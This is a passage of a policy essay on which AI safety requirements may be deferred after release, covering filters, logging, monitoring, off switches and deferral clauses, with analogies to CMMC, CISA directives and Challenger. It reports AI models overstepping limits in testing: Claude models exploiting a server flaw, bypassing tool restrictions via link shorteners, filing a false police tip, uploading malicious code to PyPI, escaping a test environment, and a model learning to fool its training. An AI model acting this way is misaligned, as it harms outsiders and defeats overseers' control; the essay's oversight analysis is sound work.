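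The rarer malicious requests are, the larger the share of blocked requests that are legitimate. Suppose a service receives a million security questions, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

This objection is weak for mass-casualty weapons, because few people need detailed help with a nerve agent and a developer can check them individually. It is much stronger for cybersecurity, because millions of people do defensive work and criminals can already download capable models. A filter achieves little if it denies the hospital engineer help that Kimi gives to anyone. But this is true only of help that open models can give. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, and filters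 on those models restrict access to the additional capability.

The best compromise is to loosen the cyber filters for defenders who verify their identity, and to give them early access to new models so they can fix flaws before the public release. Vetting favours large organisations, though, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer to vouch for them. A developer that relies on vetting to justify strict filters should have a way for such people to qualify from the day the filters take effect.

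### Which safeguards should be gates

| Harm | Limited release | General release on a hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Vetted users, with filters on except for individually checked researchers | Refusals, filters and account checks, tested together | No publication unless the model lacks the ability even after retraining |
| Serious cyberattacks | Identity checks, with looser filters for proven defenders | Filters and account checks that withstand repeated attempts | No publication if a retrained copy would help attackers much more than existing open models |
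| Sexual images of real people | A tested block on such edits | The same block, tested again on the version going out | Harmful material removed from training, and tests on retrained copies |
| Fake reviews and similar abuse | Filters may wait | A way to report abuse and close accounts, while finer filters may wait | No gate for this harm alone |

The row on sexual images is stricter than many developers would choose, but blocking a model from undressing people in images has few drawbacks, and few honest users would miss the ability. The requirement is harder to meet when a model's weights are published. Bengio and colleagues found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI, so a developer that publishes weights should assume that someone will try to retrain its model for this purpose.

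A safeguard counts as in place only if it covers every language and type of input the model accepts. A user who gets a refusal in English can ask again in Welsh or put the question in a picture, so a developer can't meet the weapons requirement with an English text filter and defer the rest. The developer can more safely defer work on reducing wrongful refusals because most users can wait for a fix, but defenders in the middle of an attack need the vetted route from the first day.

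## Monitoring, incident response and the ability to stop a system

A developer that launches with a crude filter and promises a better one relies on someone noticing if the crude one lets through more harm than expected. Most interim measures likewise assume that someone will notice if they fail. The tax office blocked outside logins to nine accounts, but without a record of logins it wouldn't know whether the block was working. Every other deferral therefore seems to depend on monitoring, so an approver who also defers monitoring would have no evidence that the rest are safe.

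That claim is slightly too broad. Anyone can see that a public report is two weeks late without monitoring the model. Victims sometimes report the harm themselves, as a restaurant owner would on reading fake reviews. An assessor can also do a closeout check on a new filter without records, by attacking it, though this won't show what got past the old filter or who needs a warning. And monitoring doesn't justify deferring a requirement when the harm is immediate and permanent, because an alert about stolen weights is of little use once the thief has the whole file.

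The claim does hold where staff could limit the harm if they knew about it and the victims might not recognise it or know whom to tell. CMMC's top level likewise bars contractors from deferring their security operations centre or incident response team. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Of these, a developer can finish only the audit before release.

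### Logs first, better detection later

Monitoring involves several tasks, and a developer can have a simple version of most of them ready on the first day.

| Part | Needed before first use | What may improve later |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A record of requests, answers and actions that neither users nor the model can alter | Faster searching |
| Alerts | A few alarms for severe harm, and someone who reads them | Fewer false alarms |
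| Response team | Named people with authority to stop the system, on call whenever it runs | Specialist staff |
| Means of stopping | A tested way to end a task, close an account and withdraw the model | Controls that switch off one feature at a time |
| Reporting | A list of whom to tell and how soon | Standard forms |
| Automated detection | Rules for the worst known harms | Most of the refinement |

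Logging comes first because nobody can create logs afterwards. A developer that starts logging in June will have no logs of what its model did in May. Detection can be improved later, since engineers can build a better detector in September and run it on logs from May if those were kept.

Anthropic needed old records to find the last of its four cases of unauthorised access, which happened in January and was found in August. Staff found it only because they were assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, and they could not have done so if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. Anthropic says it then searched more widely in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and in the second Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first. A person spending one minute on each transcript would need about 77 working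 years.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's searches also turned up milder cases, which it disclosed on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

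Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic began the review because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Staff looked first at cyber evaluations, then at other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and searched for severe incidents before milder ones. One company's report thus led another to find problems it had missed, which is a good argument for requiring developers to share incidents with each other as well as with regulators.

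In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes.

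The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not passed on, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's monitoring was weak in this area. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. A developer that reviews one transcript in ten has a 10% chance of finding a harmful act that happened once, and a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten such acts.

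The model's instructions also prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they left a gap by not prohibiting form submissions in general. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might therefore have let the tip through. Monitors also need to check for effects on people outside the exercise, whether or not the instructions prohibit the action.

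The tip did little harm because the police treated it as spam, not because of anything Anthropic did. Otherwise, a detective might have spent days on a witness who didn't exist. A developer also can't count on outsiders to notice such incidents. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic, but the police had the evidence in their own records and didn't know what it was.

In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is the right kind of interim measure when monitoring is missing, because it works even if nobody is watching. But it makes some tests less realistic, so they may understate what an agent can do with a live connection.

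The evidence for restoring access is still weak. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the disclosure, but engineers already knew about those cases when they tested the tools. The tools might do much worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model misbehaves this way once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

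### How harm grows with delay

A false tip doesn't become more false while nobody notices it. Many other harms accumulate, and for those a simple formula gives the total:

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

One of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July provides a real rate. During a cyber evaluation, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One belonged to a security company, from which the code took login credentials. At a steady 15 systems an hour, a slower response would have had these results:

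| Time until someone removes the package | Systems affected |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 |
| 1 day | 360 |
| 3 days | 1,080 |
| 81 days | 29,160 |

The bottom row is certainly unrealistic. The security company's computers install new packages automatically to scan them for malware, and if other early downloads were similar, the rate would have fallen once the scanners finished. But the rate can also rise. If each infected system passed the code to one new system every day, the first 15 would become 120 after three days and 1,920 after a week.

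The formula also helps a developer decide where to focus its effort. In AISI's July exercise, detection took three days and stopping the runs took at most an hour, so a faster off switch would have made little difference. An earlier AISI test went better. A model given an impossible task tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leaked information.

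### People who can stop the system

X noticed the problem with Grok early enough to warn its users days before it restricted the edits. Quick detection achieves little if the people who see the alert can't turn the system off without persuading someone whose revenue depends on it.

The response team therefore needs written authority to stop a system before explaining why. It makes sense to let any member on duty stop it but to require a senior manager's approval to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for a few hours. Stopping a system that a hospital relies on can hurt people, however, so the team there needs a fallback, such as an older version of the model or a paper procedure that staff have practised.

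A developer should also test its ability to stop the model before launch. Engineers can withdraw the model on an ordinary working day and measure how long the last copy takes to stop responding. The test should include copies run by cloud partners and agents in the middle of a long task, which might carry on after the developer has closed the user's account. Withdrawing a model is also easier if a good earlier version exists. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs that the model was learning to fool its training process. Anthropic could do this because it had saved a version from before the behaviour began.

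Alerts can also fail because a person wrongly dismisses them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Having a second person recheck a sample of the dismissals would also help, since a team that receives hundreds of false alarms will eventually dismiss a real warning.

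### Use inside the company

Customers, journalists and rival companies may notice when a public product misbehaves, but nobody outside the company sees a model that a developer uses only on its own code and research. Requirements that must be met before release don't apply to such a model because it isn't released. The model may also have more freedom inside the company than any customer would give it, including access to the software that runs the monitoring.

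The company's own monitoring is then the only source of evidence. By August 2026, Anthropic had extended its monitoring beyond coding to "most other forms" of internal work by its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The monitoring is largely "offline", meaning it reviews an agent's actions afterward. That is adequate when an agent writes a bad report, but when an agent can delete backups or send data out of the company, a monitor has to block the action before it takes effect.

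The law places only limited requirements on a company's internal use of its models. The EU code's decisions on acceptable risk and SB 53's safety frameworks both cover internal use, but the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so a model used only inside the company may fall outside them. SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 requires an outsider to examine the logs.

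Both regimes also require developers to report serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code allows between two and 15 days depending on the harm. The false murder tip would probably not count under either, since it injured nobody. More importantly, the time limit starts when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that looks less carefully has less to report, and it can take 81 days to notice an incident and still report it on time. A regulator should therefore ask when the incident happened and when someone noticed it, and pay attention to the gap.

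For internal use, a developer should have the monitoring needed from the first day in place before it connects a new model to its real systems. The people who read the alerts should not be the engineers whose projects the model is speeding up. An outside evaluator with access to the logs would be even better. The January incident came to light only because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside evaluator.

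### Privacy and cost

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If a developer stores every conversation, thieves may steal them, courts may demand them and employees may browse them. Some users will stop asking for help if they think a stranger might read their questions. These are strong reasons to delete logs quickly, but the January incident went undiscovered for seven months, which is a reason to keep them.

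Logging conflicts with privacy less than it seems to, because the most useful logs for monitoring and incident response are often the least private. Records of evaluations and training runs contain no customer conversations, so a developer can keep them for years. Logs of internal use mainly affect the privacy of employees, who already expect their employer to record what they do on sensitive systems. For customers, a developer can delete ordinary conversations after a short period, keep the ones that trigger an alert, and hold a separate record of what an agent did, such as which websites it contacted. Automated tools can review the logs first, so that people see only what the tools flag. A customer that can't let the developer keep anything, such as a clinic, could store the logs itself. These measures still lose evidence when a new kind of misuse involves only text and triggers no alert,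 because the conversations will be deleted before anyone thinks to look at them.

Monitoring is also expensive. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, once holidays and illness are included. Live monitors use computing power and sometimes end legitimate tasks by mistake. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Small companies can't do anything on that scale, and few need to. A firm with a translation tool can manage with logs, an alarm that rings someone's phone and a rule that the tool switches itself off if nobody answers. Spending on monitoring should rise with the damage the model could do, and a company that can't pay to monitor a dangerous model shouldn't run it.

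### If monitoring is becoming less reliable

A gate on monitoring may seem pointless if the monitoring doesn't work, because a developer could meet the requirement with a full set of logs and alerts and still miss the behaviour that matters. This objection has become more serious. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

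The objection is valid if the gate only requires that a monitor exist, but it is a poor reason to drop the gate, because a developer with worse monitoring knows less about every other gap it has deferred. AISI argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight matters more than ever because alignment remains unsolved. The gate should require a developer to show how well its monitoring works on the model it is about to use.

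A developer can test a monitor by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and counting how many it catches and how quickly. People who didn't build the monitor should choose the planted actions. If it catches all of 60, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3/60, or 5%, of actions of that kind. The true figure could be higher, because a model might find subtler ways to misbehave than the testers did. The developer should repeat the test with each new model, since a monitor that worked on one may not work on the next. If the share it misses rises from 5% to 20%, four times as many harmful actions get through, and every deferral that relied on the old figure needs to be reviewed.

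The developer should also have at least one alarm that doesn't depend on understanding the model. Records of network traffic and file changes show what an agent did, whatever it was trying to do. They can reveal an unexpected connection to a police website, though not a subtle lie in a research report.

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce scrutability. A developer might therefore have to reject a design that makes its model more capable but harder to monitor. That would put it at a disadvantage if rivals adopted the design, so it is easier to ask this of all developers at once than of one.

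If the developer can't show that its monitoring would catch severe harm, it has to limit what the model can reach. A computer with no outside connection contains a model whether or not anyone is watching, so Verma (2026) is not quite right to object, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that nobody can contain what they can't see. But someone has to check that the computer really has no outside connection, because a configuration error can leave one open, as in Anthropic's July incidents.

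## What may wait, and how to write the terms

Developers have to finish evaluations, the core of weight security, weapons filters and basic monitoring before they proceed. A remediation plan can still cover quite a lot, and most of it adds to a protection that already works. For example, if a company has a trained response team on call, its sales staff can take the incident course next month.

Six kinds of requirement usually pass the five questions:

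| Requirement | Why it can usually wait | When it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Polished public documentation | The approver already has the results and the reasoning | An assessor or a law requires the document first |
| Formal certification | The measures exist before the certificate does | The certificate would be the first independent look at a severe risk |
| Routine outside audits | They look for slow decline, which takes months to appear | Nobody independent has yet checked a core protection |
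| Training beyond key roles | Trained people are on call | Untrained staff would be the first to hear of harm |
| Tooling upgrades | People can do the same job by hand, more slowly | There is too much work to do by hand |
| Protections above the level the model's capability calls for | The attackers they would stop have little reason to try | The evaluation that set the level is unfinished |

The first exception covers documents that every other check relies on for facts, such as CMMC's system security plan. The equivalent for an AI developer is a record of which version of the model is running, what it can access and which tests cover that version. The record can be rough, but it has to exist on the first day.

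The last row is the easiest to abuse. A developer can claim that its model doesn't need stronger weight security only if it has measured what the model can do, so a developer with an unfinished evaluation can't use this row. Developers also have to consider their next model, because secure buildings take a long time to construct.

### Google's late model card

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is one well-known test of the case for letting documentation wait. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests. A week later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology,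 who called the card's account of the safety evaluations "meager". A longer report followed in late June.

If Google had done the tests, the missing model card didn't make the model more dangerous. But outsiders had only the company's word that it had done them. Google didn't share the model with Britain's AISI until after the release, so the institute couldn't vouch for the model at launch either. For three weeks, businesses and researchers had to decide whether to build on the model with no account of its tests, and for about ten more weeks they had only an account with little detail. Those weeks were also the best time for outsiders to find any mistakes in the tests.

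The delay would have mattered much less if an official with the power to refuse the release had seen the results first. No official had that power, so the public document was the only outside check on Google's decision. A developer can therefore polish the document later, but on release day it should publish a page or two on which tests it ran, on which version, and with what results.

Google's wording also left the deadline open. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became "generally available", on a date Google would choose, and a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Because Google called the March release a preview, it could delay the detailed report while the public was already using the model.

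Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google's AI division of a breach of trust. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The division's public index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, now has entries as recent as July 2026. It gives the date of each card's latest update, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, so a reader can't tell from it that that model's first card was late. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary by the time of release, so they can defer only what goes beyond it.

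### A clause for deferrals

The clause below could go into a purchase contract, a licence or a developer's own safety framework. A developer may release a system with a requirement unmet only on these terms:

1. **Eligible items.** The requirement is on the attached list. The developer must meet every other requirement before release.
2. **Cap.** No more than three requirements are open at once.
3. **Interim measure.** Each open requirement has an interim measure against the same harm, and someone who did not build the measure has tested it before release.
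4. **Date.** Each open requirement has a calendar date, at most 180 days after release, which nobody may extend.
5. **Owner.** A named person is responsible for the repair and controls the money and staff it needs.
6. **Notice.** On release day, the developer publishes the subject and date of each open requirement. It gives details that would help an attacker only to the approver.
7. **Closeout check.** An assessor chosen by the approver tests the repair and confirms by the date that it works.
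8. **Loss of permission.** If the assessor has not confirmed the repair by the date, the permission named in the plan ends that day without a further decision.

Without a list of items that may be deferred, people argue on release day about what can wait, while customers are expecting the product. The person who knows the system best is then often the one with the most to lose from a delay.

The cap of three deferrals is there because thirty small deferrals can each look harmless while the same four engineers are supposed to watch all thirty interim measures. The number three is a judgement, and it is far stricter than CMMC's limit of 22 minor gaps. A low cap suits AI for now because people know little about how gaps in AI safety combine.

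An untested interim measure may not match what the approver was promised, as the NRC learned with the dedicated operator at Davis-Besse. Testing a phone line for urgent reports, for example, can be as simple as calling it at three in the morning.

If the plan has no calendar date, a fix can be "coming soon" for months without missing a deadline. A date is also weak without an owner, and an owner without a budget can do little more than report the delay. Because repairs stalled at Veterans Affairs, the clause requires an owner who controls money and staff.

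Public notice is the term developers are most likely to resist, because announcing a security gap shows attackers where to look. This is a good reason to keep the details private, but a notice such as "staff training, due 12 March" gives an attacker almost nothing. Without any notice, customers can't take their own precautions, and nobody outside the company knows that a deadline has passed.

Without an independent closeout check, the owner of the repair decides whether it worked. The approver has to choose the assessor early, because otherwise the permission could end while a developer who has done everything right is still waiting for an assessor.

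The last term fails if the penalty is too severe to enforce. Few officials would shut down a service with a million users because a training course was late, and the developer knows it. The plan should therefore set a proportionate penalty that takes effect automatically when the deadline is missed, such as suspending new sign-ups or a single feature. Otherwise someone has to decide to enforce the deadline, and it is easier to extend it by another month.

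FedRAMP is about to try several of these terms on cloud providers, which must follow new rules on finding and fixing flaws from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) announced in June that providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. It will revoke the certification of any that still aren't ready after that date. The programme had planned a seven-month grace period ending in January 2028, but shortened it to three months and brought it forward after a new federal directive on software flaws. The March deadline will be hardest to enforce if a provider that many agencies depend on isn't ready.

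### Repair times under federal deadlines

Federal agencies offer the best evidence on whether a fixed date speeds up repairs. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. The average repair time fell from 149 days before the deadline was set to 20 days by 2019, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*.

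Despite the average, many repairs were late. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found that over four years agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws, or roughly 70%, within the required 30 days. The rate reached 87% by 2017 and then fell, and officials blamed the drop on a 35-day government shutdown. These figures are fairly reliable because the department validated the repairs instead of relying on the agencies' reports. GAO found that the department did not consistently validate agencies' work under its other directives.

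In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01. It created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were already exploiting and set a deadline for fixing each one. At first, most deadlines were one week, two weeks or six months. By spring 2022, most were three weeks.

*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports the results up to 2023. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at the agencies bound by the directive, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but weren't bound. If the agencies would have improved only as much as the others without the directive, they would still have had 69 overdue flaws for every 100 they had before it, instead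 of 28.

That comparison is rough. CISA was judging its own directive, and organisations that sign up for free scanning may care more about security than most. But the organisations not bound by the directive could also use the catalogue to set priorities, so the comparison may understate the directive's total effect.

Data from the security company Bitsight, which scanned more than a million organisations, support the same conclusion. According to The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others*, the median repair took 174 days for flaws on CISA's list and 621 days for others. Part of that difference must come from the flaws themselves, since people hurry to fix what criminals are using. About 40% of organisations other than federal agencies met CISA's deadlines. Federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet them, which would put the agencies at around 65%.

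According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Directive 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. Deadlines and mandatory reporting therefore seem to get much of the work done without penalties, but they also seem to leave about a third of it late, which is too much for an AI safeguard that people rely on.

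CISA replaced this approach on 10 June 2026 with *BOD 26-04*. The deadline now depends on whether the vulnerable system is open to the public, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if at least three of these are true, and can wait for the next major upgrade if none is. Most other flaws get 14 or 60 days. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that CISA found 1% of agencies' flaws had to be fixed within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

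The new system can also allow more time when an agency takes interim measures. Suppose attackers are using an automated attack to exploit a flaw in a public server, but gain only partial control. The agency has three days to fix it. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, which has the full table of outcomes, gives a limit of 14 days for the same flaw on a server that the public can't reach. If the attack gives total control, however, the limit is three days whether or not the public can reach the server. An AI approver could similarly allow 60 days to add a missing spam detector if the developer limits new accounts, and 14 if anyone can sign up.

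Agencies don't have to meet the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They also pointed out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. That omission would matter more in AI, where a developer may discover a way around its filters that nobody knows how to block. The developer can then promise only to limit exposure, so the approver should treat its plan as a request for a waiver, not as a remediation plan.

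### Contractors that claimed security they lacked

US defence contractors have long had to report how well they meet the 110 security requirements behind CMMC Level 2. For years most of them scored themselves, and some of the scores were far off. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected its score 11 months later, after the government had subpoenaed it, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

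LOGZONE, a logistics firm in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors later scored it at −170, as DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports. The two companies were among several that settled under the False Claims Act:

| Company | Settlement | How the government learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | A whistleblower's lawsuit |
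| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Its own assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | A whistleblower's lawsuit |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | A whistleblower, formerly the company's director of cybersecurity |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | $1.75 million | The company disclosed it |

MORSECORP admitted the facts, while LOGZONE, Honeywell and ILC settled without admitting liability. Five settlements can't show how common false scores are, since they don't include companies with honest ones. But only one of the five came to light through a government assessment. The three whistleblowers each received about 18% of the settlement, which gives employees a strong reason to speak up. An approver who relies on a company's own closeout check would need the same kind of luck to discover that it was false.

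The penalties are also slow and fairly small. The whistleblower sued Honeywell in March 2022, and the company settled in August 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Honeywell paid about 2.1 times the sum labelled as restitution, and LOGZONE paid exactly twice. If restitution is roughly what a company gains from a false statement, a company that expects less than an even chance of being caught can still expect to profit. Legal costs and lost business change that calculation, but a test before the deadline is still much better than a fine four years later.

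Companies that admit their failings get some credit. Aero Turbine reported its own, and the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* acknowledges its cooperation. A deferral clause can go further by making it lawful to admit a gap in advance.

The ILC case suggests that a 180-day remediation plan might have worked for part of the problem. The government alleged failures between 2018 and 2024, including unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, told Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, that the company was in compliance by that October. If so, the problems were fixed about four months after the purchase, and 180 days would have been long enough. But CMMC would not have let the company defer the missing security plans to a remediation plan.

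### Eight gaps on release day

Suppose an invented developer, Fenwick, plans to open its new assistant to the public on Monday 1 February 2027. The assistant reads text and images, writes code and runs only on Fenwick's service. An earlier version came close to the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. That morning, eight requirements are unmet:

| Gap | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
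| Testers ran the biological weapons evaluation on an earlier version only | Gate | Further training may have added abilities, and the other safeguards depend on the result |
| Nobody has tested the weapons filter on images | Gate | A user could get past the text filter with a photograph, and nobody can take the answer back |
| Eleven contractors can reach the weights without a second person's approval | Gate | A theft is permanent |
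| Engineers have never tested withdrawing the copies that a cloud partner runs | Gate | Every interim measure assumes that Fenwick can stop the model |
| The full technical report is half written | May wait | The approver has the results, and the summary required by law is ready |
| The ISO/IEC 42001 audit is not until June | May wait | The procedures are in use, and outsiders have tested the severe-risk safeguards |
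| Sales staff have not taken the incident course | May wait | The response team and the support desk have |
| The automatic detector for fake reviews is unfinished | May wait | Review sites can delete the posts, and staff can look for them by hand |

Fenwick has four deferrable gaps and a cap of three, so it has to close one before release. This is easy because the gates delay the launch anyway. Repeating the biological evaluation takes nearly two weeks, and the sales staff finish their course in that time.

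Engineers remove the contractors' access the same afternoon, which they would have to do even if Fenwick cancelled the launch. The withdrawal test takes a day and reveals one copy that keeps answering for 40 minutes, a fault the engineers fix. Testing the filter on images would take a month, so Fenwick launches with image input switched off on its servers. It must then meet the image requirement before switching image input on.

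The new evaluation gives no worse a result than the old one, and the approver allows the release on 15 February with three deferrals:

| Open requirement | Owner and date | Interim measure | Closeout check | What ends if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Head of evaluations, 1 March | A two-page summary of tests and results, which a colleague from another team has checked against the records | An outside expert compares the report with the test records | New sign-ups |
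| Fake-review detector | Head of user safety, 16 April | Two people read complaints and inspect 500 accounts a day, and in a trial found 27 of 30 planted accounts | The assessor plants 60 new accounts, and the detector must find at least 54 | Free accounts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Chief operating officer, 30 July | An internal audit of the same procedures, which the approver has spot-checked | An auditor accepted by the approver issues the certificate | Sales to customers whose contracts require it |

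Fenwick publishes the three subjects and dates on the day of release. It keeps the 500-account figure private, because a spammer could use it to work out the chance of being caught.

Many of these answers change if Fenwick wants to publish the weights. The biological evaluation then has to include copies that testers have retrained to remove the refusals. Switching off image input no longer helps, because anyone with the weights can switch it back on and delete the filter, so the model has to be safe with image input on and no filter. The contractors' access matters only until publication. No withdrawal test can succeed, so Fenwick would need strong evidence that it will never have to recall the model.

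The technical report also becomes a gate, because companies that run the model themselves need to know its limits before they build on it, and Fenwick can't reach all of them later with a correction. Fenwick can't defer the fake-review detector, because it won't see what people do on their own computers and so can't keep a promise to detect fake reviews later. The approver has to decide whether to grant a waiver, which means accepting that abuse permanently. A waiver is probably reasonable for fake reviews.

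The certificate and the sales training can still wait, because they concern the company rather than the copies of the model. But if Fenwick misses a deadline, the approver can no longer withdraw permission to use the model. The penalty would have to be the loss of something Fenwick still needs, such as permission to publish its next model.

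## Keeping a gate from being waived, reclassified or rewritten

Fenwick passed its four gates before it launched, but its managers could have launched on 1 February without openly breaking a rule by waiving the biological evaluation, arguing that the test of an earlier version was enough, or rewriting the company's framework over the weekend. A regulator could also have suspended the requirement for every developer. Real gates have failed in all of these ways, usually with some warning.

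| How the gate fails | Who does it | Warning sign | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Whoever may grant exceptions | The same exception, repeated for the same reason | Space shuttle booster seals |
| Unclear wording | A developer that interprets its own rule | An explanation of the rule that first appears with the release | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Rewriting | The author of the rule | A looser text shortly before a model would trigger the old one | Anthropic's promise to pause |
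| Suspension | The authority itself | A start date that approaches before suppliers, assessors or standards are ready | CMMC and the EU's AI Act |

### Seven waivers for one constraint

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, although the engineers' model had predicted a maximum of 0.090. The backup ring had held but was also damaged.

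Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, responded by imposing a "launch constraint". By the centre's definition, this stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. This was close to a gate, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did so six times in a row before Challenger and again for Challenger. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting data before each flight on whether the latest damage was within past experience. In practice, engineers could now satisfy the constraint by discussing the seals instead of fixing them.

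The waivers also relied on an interim measure that may have made the damage worse. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the rings, and managers believed it was safe to fly if the test used 200 pounds per square inch. But the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% to 56% when technicians raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds, and reached 88% at 200. Mulloy and the contractor's engineers knew about this link.

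Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The waivers were one of several causes. The constraint followed damage to a nozzle joint, but the seal that failed was in another kind of joint. The weather was much colder than on any earlier launch, and the contractor's managers overruled their engineers, who had advised against launching. Still, without a waiver, Challenger would have stayed on the ground until someone solved the nozzle problem or showed that it would not recur.

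The Presidential Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or any of the waivers. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the level above, but nothing forced anyone at that level to consider them.

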